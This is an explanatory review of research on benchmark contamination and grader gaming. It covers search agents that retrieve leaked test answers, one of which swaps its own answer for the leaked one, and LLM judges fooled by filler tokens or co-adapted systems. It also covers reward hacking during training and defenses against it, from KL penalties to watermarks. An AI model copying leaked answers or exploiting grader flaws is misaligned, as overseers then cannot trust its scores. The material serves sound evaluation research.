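A model with web access can look up the answers while it takes the test. According to CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, this can happen even with a test written after the model's release, when the answers can't have leaked into its training data.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions. In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one in the leaked copy.

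The contaminated questions might have been easier than the others, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. Since they make up 3.4% of the test, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score. Newer pages on other sites may contain answers too, because scores fell when the researchers excluded pages published after the test's release. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

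In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical tests to look for leaks across the wider web. Their main agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an old test based on Indian medical entrance exams. On MedQA, a test based on US licensing exams, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time just before it found the answer online and 90% of the time just after.

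The paper's headline figure, inflation of up to 4%, is less convincing. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those for which no suspicious web address came up (20.8%). The two scores cover different sets of questions. The researchers detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which could have raised the score by at most two percentage points.

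A leak can also be common but have little effect on scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could have raised its score only slightly.

Anthropic has corrected its own scores for this problem on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online. In a revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reports that an improved detector found three more unintended solutions by its best single agent. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The detector also flagged 11 solutions by a team of agents. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved eight, so marking all 11 wrong would have overstated the effect of the leaks. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

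Agents can also contaminate the web for later agents. Han and colleagues warn that when researchers publish an agent's search logs, the test questions and answers in them spread beyond their original source. The team published its own complete logs so that others could check the results, and it is hard to see how to allow such checks without that risk.

Leaks through training and search can also combine. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether search agents are searching or "just verifying what they already know". According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, three Chinese models finished many BrowseComp questions in very few searches, as if checking a remembered answer, but needed far more for LiveBrowseComp's time-sensitive questions. Harder questions would also take more searches, so the search counts alone don't prove that the models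 had memorized BrowseComp.

### When people and LLM judges agree

All these leaks involve the questions or answers. The other problem begins with a grader that works well.

UMBRELA is an open reproduction of the system that Microsoft's Bing uses to assess search results. It uses an LLM to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. At the 2024 TREC evaluation of systems that retrieve text for language models, UMBRELA's developers compared its ranking of 75 submissions with a ranking based on human assessments. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on only about 5.5% of pairs. The developers concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment.

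Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that weak submissions inflated the agreement, because any grader can tell a bad system from a good one. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so the human and LLM rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. People usually run such tests to choose between good systems. But human assessors had covered only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement about systems with similar scores may be noise in the human ranking.

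Clarke's team had also entered two systems in the competition that used an LLM to judge passages. One reranked the organizers' baseline results, raising them from ninth place to fourth by human assessment. The other, which the team designed to exploit automatic grading, collected the top results of 15 preliminary searches and ordered them by GPT-4o's judgments. It ranked fifth when UMBRELA graded the results and 28th when people did.

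### The co-adaptation spiral

Dietz argues that such successes eventually make the judge useless for evaluation, in four steps.

1. *Researchers validate a judge.* It agrees with people about the systems that exist at the time, few of which contain an LLM judge.
2. *Developers build the judge into their systems.* They use it to rerank pages, filter training data or supply rewards. The systems improve, and people confirm the improvement.
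3. *The judge now grades systems that contain something like itself.* A high score partly reflects access to the judge's own signal, but the original validation covered different systems.
4. *Industry and academia adopt the wrong systems.* The leaderboard still looks healthy, so nobody notices, and more developers copy the winners.

Clarke and Dietz simulated the third step by reordering the passages in every TREC submission according to UMBRELA's grades and grading the results with UMBRELA again. The reranking consistently improved the submissions by human assessment. The table shows how tau changed.

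| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reranked systems, tau was −0.40, meaning the judge and the people ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 with people, so a developer who relied on UMBRELA would think there was almost nothing left to improve.

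The simulation is a worst case, since every system used exactly the grades that later determined its score. Agreement fell most across the top 60 systems. Among the top 15 and top 20, it was already weak and fell only slightly. Reranking also made the best systems more alike, and 27 queries are too few to reliably order systems that people score within 0.04 of each other.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, and Clarke and Dietz's simulation supports the third. Nobody has yet documented the fourth, in which developers adopt an inferior system because of a circular score. In the simulation, the reranked systems were better than the originals. The more immediate problem is that developers can no longer use the judge's scores to choose between improvements.

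### What inside knowledge is worth

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system gains from knowing more about its grader. The system, Crucible, writes reports with citations. The grader checks whether each citation supports its sentence and how many "nuggets" the report covers. A nugget is a key fact, written as a question with its accepted answers. Human assessors wrote the nuggets for all 19 report topics without help from an LLM.

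Crucible could use the grader's prompts to discard sentences that would fail. This raised the citation score by 18% to 20%, and by up to 33% with an additional filter. Discarding sentences usually lowered the share of nuggets covered, because fewer sentences were left. When the researchers gave Crucible the nuggets, it covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both the nuggets and the prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. This last result is an upper limit, because a real system would have to guess the nuggets, although Crucible did guess some of them unaided.

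The researchers read two of the reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one written with both kinds of inside knowledge. They could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, but one researcher found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

Early results from TREC 2025 give a better comparison with human judgment. In one track, a team raised its automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99 by filtering citations with the grader's own check, and its filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the same team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores apparently didn't reflect differences that people could see.

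### Preference leakage

A system can share its grader's preferences even if it contains no judge. Suppose a developer uses a GPT model to write training examples for a new model, then uses the same GPT model, or a close relative, to grade the new model's output. The new model has learned to write like its grader, which may give it higher scores for the resemblance even if no test questions have leaked. Researchers call this preference leakage, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a paper whose title describes it as a contamination problem.

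Awuni and colleagues measured a modest preference for models from the judge's own family. A bias toward models trained on the judge's output might be similar in size, but they did not test such models. If familiar wording explains most of the family preference, training on a judge's text could produce the same bias. A developer might not know that a model had been trained on the judge's output, since the web contains plenty of unlabeled chatbot text.

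### Can a system copy every safeguard?

Dietz argues that developers can build any safeguard in the judge into the system as well. For example, if an evaluation uses several judges or varies the prompt, developers can do the same in training. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language account of the argument, adds that judges from different companies still share much of their training text. Fresh human judgment is the exception, because developers can't build the judgments of future assessors into a current system.

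The argument is strongest for safeguards that developers know about. Crucible reached near-perfect scores only when the researchers gave it the secret nuggets, so secrecy had been limiting its scores. Copying also costs money and is never exact. But a secret may be easier to guess than it seems, especially if an LLM proposed the nuggets and people only approved them. Dietz also points out that, even without copying, a judge can't distinguish two answers on a point it knows nothing about, so it will be least useful for evaluating the best systems.

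### Accident, neglect and intent

Most of this contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Spiesberger and colleagues think the duplicates they found are probably accidental. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores, fixed the error. Dietz and colleagues stress that a developer who honestly tries to improve a system can end up with prompts or nuggets similar to the grader's. In the clear cases of deliberate gaming, Crucible and Clarke's second TREC entry, researchers were openly trying to expose a weakness.

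Benchmarks often include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and delete the test from their training data. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA whose uploaders had deliberately removed the marker. The uploaders' motives are unknown, and they may only have wanted a tidier file.

Developers can also decide not to look for leaks. Godey and colleagues did not decontaminate their training data, because the developers of the models they would compare against had either kept their data secret or not decontaminated extensively. They describe the choice as a game between developers, in which the best move is to tolerate some contamination, or even add more, if a higher test score outweighs the loss in text quality and mild contamination is hard to detect.

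They also trained a model, Garlic, on data that included the test sets, and labeled it openly as such. Even when test questions made up to 75% of its training mix, Garlic outscored comparable open models only moderately, and its writing got somewhat worse. A developer who cheated this way would therefore gain less than one might expect. None of these studies shows a company secretly training on a test, but only open projects such as Olmo publish enough data for anyone to check.

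## Defenses: what has been tested and what has held

The table below lists the main defenses against text that exploits AI graders, along with the evidence for each, whether the opponent in the tests could adapt, and who reported the results. The opponent may be a marketer who rewrites pages or a language model in training, which drifts toward whatever its grader overrates. Who reports a result matters because the designers of a defense usually choose the attacks they test it on. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, reports of a reward model's resistance to gaming come from the model's own makers.

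| Defense | Evidence | Could the opponent adapt? | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Proofs and training experiments | Yes | Several research groups |
| Ensembles of reward models | Training experiments | Yes | The ensembles' designers |
| Retraining a grader on known failures | Tests on fixed phrases, a few training runs | In a few tests | The graders' designers |
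| Running tests or checking answers | Training experiments and audits | Yes | Designers and outside auditors |
| Detectors that read a page | Tests on fixed collections | No | The detectors' designers |
| Signals about accounts and coordination | One network in China | No | The method's designers |
| Trust based on links | Two decades of web search | Yes, in search | Search companies and academics |
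| Watermarks in machine-written text | Laboratory tests | Yes | Designers and outside attackers |
| Signed provenance records | None for optimized text | No | Nobody |
| Removing duplicates | Tests of model quality | No | Makers of training sets |
| Caps per source | None for optimized text | No | Nobody |
| Text from before 2022 | Use as clean comparison text | No, the archive is fixed | Researchers who built detectors |
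| A steady share of fresh human data | Theory and small experiments | In one small test | The methods' designers |
| Google's spam policy for AI answers | Announcements only | Yes, but no results exist | Google |
| China's campaign against AI misuse | Removal totals and one network's behavior | Yes | The government and academics |

Most tests that include an adapting opponent are small. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning. Only seven of the studies tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each with a single task or a few models.

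### Keeping a model close to its starting point

The usual protection during training is the KL penalty. From the average reward, the developer subtracts β times the KL divergence between the model and its starting version, so a higher score brings no net gain if the model has to change too much to get it. The idea is that a reward model is most accurate on text similar to its training data.

The penalty depends on how often a model changes its behavior, not on how large the grader's mistake is. Suppose a model's answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and it gives a certain strange answer once in a million times. Raising that answer's share to 1% costs

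KL = 0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

If scores follow a bell curve, an answer that rare scores about 4.75. Giving it 1% of the time raises the average reward by 0.0475, which is less than the penalty when β is 1. But if the grader mistakenly gives that answer 100 points, the average rises by 1, or 12 times the penalty, so the model gains reward from the mistake while staying close to its starting point.

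*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if a grader's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and be no more useful than it. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are more common than any exponential curve would allow. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the KL penalty does produce better answers.

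The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. In one, they searched for strings with extreme scores. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. That is reassuring about extreme scores, but they acknowledge that the other condition, that a grader's errors don't depend on the answer, seems to fail in practice. For example, a grader that overrates long answers violates it.

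Experiments give little support for relying on the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it only stopped a model earlier along the same curve. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for an LLM judge. The researchers tried five penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found about the same amount of reward hacking with each.

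The penalty also holds back good changes along with bad ones. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made a model cheat less than it had at the start. A strong penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty the most common solution, but instead proposes steering training toward answers that the reward model scores accurately.

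### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also average the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to fool most of them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five at Google. For a summarization task, they generated up to 64 summaries of each text and picked the one with the highest score. The pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and differed only in their final training, and 90% with five that were also pretrained separately.

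The judge in this comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A separate language model not trained on those preferences also favored the ensembles. Using an ensemble means training and running five models instead of one.

The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In one set of human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long, although the ones people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

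Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula. If J judges make errors of equal size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can never reach 2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading LLM judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

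Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes the remaining error worse. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have light tails and a mean of zero, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v·log K), where v is the variance of the judges' average error. With one judge and 1,000 answers, this limit is 3.7 times the judge's typical error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 2.9 times one judge's typical error with five judges and 2.6 times with a thousand.

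Checking for disagreement among judges can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, their scores look the same as those of accurate judges reading lists that are one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a test result, can distinguish the two cases.

### Retraining on known failures

Developers can add examples of successful tricks to a grader's training data, labeled as failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. Their model had stopped solving problems and was replying with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The LLM judge accepted these as correct answers, and some judges accepted even a single colon.

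To train a better grader, the researchers had a language model solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled those sentences as wrong answers. They trained the grader, Master-RM, on these sentences and 160,000 ordinary examples. In tests of ten replies that contained no answer, across five sets of questions, the smaller version of Master-RM accepted the replies 0.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

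Those comparisons overstate the effect of the added examples. An earlier grader, built from the same base model with only the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%, so most of the advantage over general-purpose models came from training a specialized grader. The added examples did reduce the worst result for any phrase and question set from 11.5% to 2.9%, and agreement with human graders hardly changed. Asking a judge to reason aloud and taking a majority vote of five attempts was an unreliable defense, and it made the problem much worse with one smaller judge.

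The researchers kept the ten test phrases out of the training data, but the phrases were fixed in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested Master-RM during reinforcement learning, where a model could search for new ones. They describe a harder test of a similar method, in which researchers retrained judges on phrases found by a search. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

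*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for AI agents, reports more success with a simpler repair. An agent in training had learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which confused the LLM judge into passing wrong answers. Adding a check on style stopped the hacking, but the paper doesn't report how long that lasted under further training. *No Free Checker* warns that a single correction stops working after another round of training, because training moves the model toward the grader's remaining errors.

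### Running the work instead of rating it

For some tasks, a program can check the work directly, so fluent prose has no effect on the score. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review compared two graders on 500 competition math problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones because of their format. An LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning, but a model can exploit a grader that accepts wrong ones.

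An experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) provides the best evidence that an exact checker resists adaptation. A search program proposed 16 changes to a computer program at each of 250 steps and always kept the version with the highest score. With an exact checker, the true reward rose to 0.869. With a grader trained on examples and never updated, the search found a flaw within about 15 steps and the true reward stayed at 0.178. When the researchers corrected the learned grader against real results in every round, the true reward reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end, but it remained far below the exact checker's result.

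Software tests are often less exact than they appear. In another study from the review, an attacking program tried to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with fixes known to be wrong. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. Even a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not capture the original problem. Someone also has to write and repair the tests, though this can be cheap. One project fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

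Most web pages contain no code that a grader can run. A grader can compare a page's claims with a trusted source, but a writer can pass that check by making fewer claims. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded a model for summaries consistent with the original article, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. They used an ensemble of reward models, all of which had this fault.

### Signals that cost something to fake

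A detector that reads only the page has the same weakness as a grader that reads only the page, because the writer controls all of its input. Chu and colleagues' detector catches about 92% of optimized texts, so roughly one in 12 gets past it. If a writer can run the detector and each new draft has the same independent chance of passing, the writer will need about 12 drafts on average, which a language model can produce for pennies. Real drafts resemble each other, which makes the task harder, but the writer also learns from each failure.

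The published tests don't include such a writer, but detectors still missed many optimized texts in them. The best existing method that Chu and colleagues tried, a classifier based on word frequencies, had an F1 score of 0.88 overall but found only 42% of lightly optimized texts. Gemini, prompted to act as a detector, found 4% of the texts that people had optimized by hand. A detector can still remove carelessly optimized text with little effort, if its owner accepts that it will also remove some legitimate pages.

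Faking an account's history takes time or money. Suppose a citation in an AI answer is worth $15 to a seller. Twelve drafts at a cent each cost far less than that, but an old account with real followers, at $500, pays for itself only after 34 citations. The seller can spread that price over many articles, so checking account history deters sellers only if the platform closes the account before it earns back the $500.

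In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped, coordination was easier to see than optimization, and its signs were visible without judging any article's style. For the median small client on Bilibili, accounts shared 61.5% of their active weeks with another account promoting the same client, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. The network's accounts also had hardly any followers, while genuine news outlets in the same searches had a median of 913.

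But the accounts' operators had no reason to hide from this method. An operator could stagger the posts, though this would slow the campaign. Some operators may already be getting around checks on an account's age, since 250 accounts had old registrations but published nothing until 2024 or later, and another 69 had resumed posting after at least a year of silence. Platforms would also have to pay for investigations and appeals, because honest users sometimes post about the same product at the same time.

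Links from trusted sites are another signal that is hard to fake. TrustRank removed nearly all the spam from the top groups of sites in its 2003 test, but people later bought links and took over trusted domains. A developer who relied on links today would also lose good pages from new or obscure sites.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds as it writes. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023 as *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, each word determines a random-looking division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words for the next position. The model then favors green ones. Someone who knows the rule counts the green words, g, in a text of T words. If half the vocabulary is green, the test is

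z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-word text with 140 green words gives z = 5.7, which ordinary writing would reach less than once in ten million times. If someone rewrites half the text and only half of the new words are green, the expected count falls to 120 and z to 2.8. Ordinary writing reaches that about once in 430 texts, so a filter with a threshold of 2.8 would wrongly flag about 23 million of 10 billion human-written pages.

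Attackers have found methods that work better than simple rewriting. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reports that an attacker could spend under $50 to learn enough about a watermark's rule to remove the mark or forge it in other text, with an average success rate of over 80%. A rival could use forgery to make honest writing look machine-written.

The other limitation is that developers have to add the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a machine wrote a page, which doesn't establish that anyone optimized it for AI graders.

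Provenance records take the opposite approach and identify trustworthy material. A publisher or camera attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits. C2PA, a standard backed by large technology and media companies, works this way, mainly for images and video. Text easily loses its record when someone copies it into another page. A valid signature also proves only who signed, and a GEO company can sign its own articles. The records could still help a developer confirm that an article came from a particular newspaper. Publishers would need new software, and honest writers who don't use it would be at a disadvantage.

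### Cleaning and dating the training data

Removing duplicates is already routine. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, it removed three-quarters of the documents that had passed the rule-based filters. It mostly takes computing time, but it misses reworded articles. In Tang and colleagues' data, only 14% of the promotional articles had a nearly identical title on another account. Matching the full text might find more copies, though it would still miss fresh rewrites. Tang and colleagues recommend that answer engines also merge copies before writing an answer, so that one campaign doesn't look like many independent sources, but nobody has tested this against the network.

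A developer could also cap how much text comes from any one source. In the same data, 116 accounts published 27.5% of the network's 466,357 promotional articles, or about 1,100 each, while the others averaged 181. A limit of 181 articles per account would therefore remove roughly 23% of the total, at least. But the network could open more accounts, and it was already growing that way. On Bilibili, active accounts rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while promotional articles per account rose only from 54 to 62. A cap on each website would be harder to escape, but it would also discard legitimate material from large sites.

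Text from before 2022 has a different kind of protection, because it was written before today's AI graders existed. Chu and colleagues used pages from before October 2022 as examples that nobody had optimized for answer engines. An archive's own capture date is the safest evidence of a page's age, since site owners can put any date on a page. Old collections still contain ordinary search spam, as ClueWeb09 did.

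A model trained only on a dated collection would lack information about later events, products, laws and medical findings, and this gap grows every year. If the model searches the live web for that information when answering, it is exposed to optimized pages again. A dated collection is therefore more useful as a fixed part of a training set, or as a reference for measuring change, than as the whole set.

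The remaining option is a steady supply of new human material. In the theoretical example of retraining on winners, gamed text settled at 41% of output when half of each round's data was original and at 7% when 90% was. Buying that much new writing is unrealistic. Even 1% of a trillion-token training set would be about 7.5 billion words, which would cost $750 million at 10 cents a word, and someone would have to check that the writers hadn't used chatbots.

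Human judgments are much cheaper than human text. Ten thousand comparisons at $5 each would cost $50,000, enough to retrain or test a grader regularly. Aouad and colleagues found that adding more judgments keeps helping, with diminishing returns. In evaluations, developers also can't build new judgments into a system beforehand.

### Google's policy for AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the sentence that defines spam in its search policies. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old sentence covered attempts to deceive users or manipulate the search system into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate Google's AI-generated answers. Google presented this as a clarification of existing rules, so the change serves more as clearer notice to site owners than as a new technical defense.

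Google says it finds violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers, and that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. It does not say how many sites it has acted against for manipulating AI answers. Neither Google nor anyone else appears to have published figures on whether the answers have improved.

*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech on why enforcement at the source is difficult. One reason is that the offender may not own the page. In the experiment by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, planted text reached research agents through pages that anyone could edit. Demoting a whole forum for one planted comment would punish its other users, and removing the comment is up to the forum.

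Google's rules also differ by region. In most of the world, a newspaper that hosts promotional pages to exploit its reputation can receive a manual penalty. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead treat those pages as separate from the rest of the site, so they must rank on their own merits. Like the 2016 change to Penguin, this does less harm to honest publishers but also deters abuse less.

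### China's campaign

China's government has gone further and carried out removals. After the March 2026 television broadcast about a fictitious fitness tracker, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against AI misuse. A bulletin on the campaign's second phase listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Chinese law already required advertisements to be recognizable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabeled promotional articles online.

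Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals measure how much enforcement took place, not whether it worked. They also cover fake news, impersonation, violent material and harm to minors, and Xinhua doesn't give a separate figure for GEO.

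The best evidence about results comes from Tang and colleagues, who followed one network before and after the broadcast. The number of its accounts that published promotional articles each month did not fall. Among 135 accounts with at least 20 promotional articles in each period, the share of ranked lists, the format shown on television, fell from 54% to 40%. Articles built around shoppers' questions increased across the network. The researchers could study only accounts that still existed in October 2026, so they may have missed some that the authorities had closed. They also couldn't tell whether suppliers changed formats to avoid enforcement or because clients wanted something else.

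Reporting on the trade is consistent with this. In June 2026, Beijing Youth Daily found that the exposure had made GEO services better known. Sellers who had offered to influence a model's answers now offered to improve the "accuracy" of its knowledge of a brand. AI assistants also recommended the sellers. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants for good GEO companies in October, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network.

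China also has voluntary industry standards for GEO, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). They cover manipulation, contracts, prices and how results are measured. The companies causing most of the trouble probably don't accept them.

Official action did affect what users saw in one case. The network had published articles defending a stock-advisory company that a regulator had penalized, but 19 of 25 AI answers about the company's reliability mentioned the penalty. A regulator's public record is difficult for a marketing firm to imitate, and an assistant can weigh it against the praise. Creating such records requires investigating individual companies, which takes far longer than deleting posts.

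### How this compares with search

Search engines never found a permanent defense either. They began relying on links to counter keyword stuffing, then responded to link farms with TrustRank and Penguin, and spammers later exploited the reputations of trusted sites. These defenses were still worth building. Google's results contained less affiliate spam at the end of the year that Bevendorff and colleagues studied than at the start, even though much of the spam returned between updates.

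AI graders may need repairs more often than search engines do, because a model in training can try thousands of answers in the time a spammer waits for one page to rank. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers replaced a flawed grader with a perfectly reliable one at regular intervals. When the flaw would have halted the model's progress, using the reliable grader on every tenth training step kept the model learning, though more slowly. To prevent a complete collapse, researchers had to use the reliable grader on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the flawed grader.
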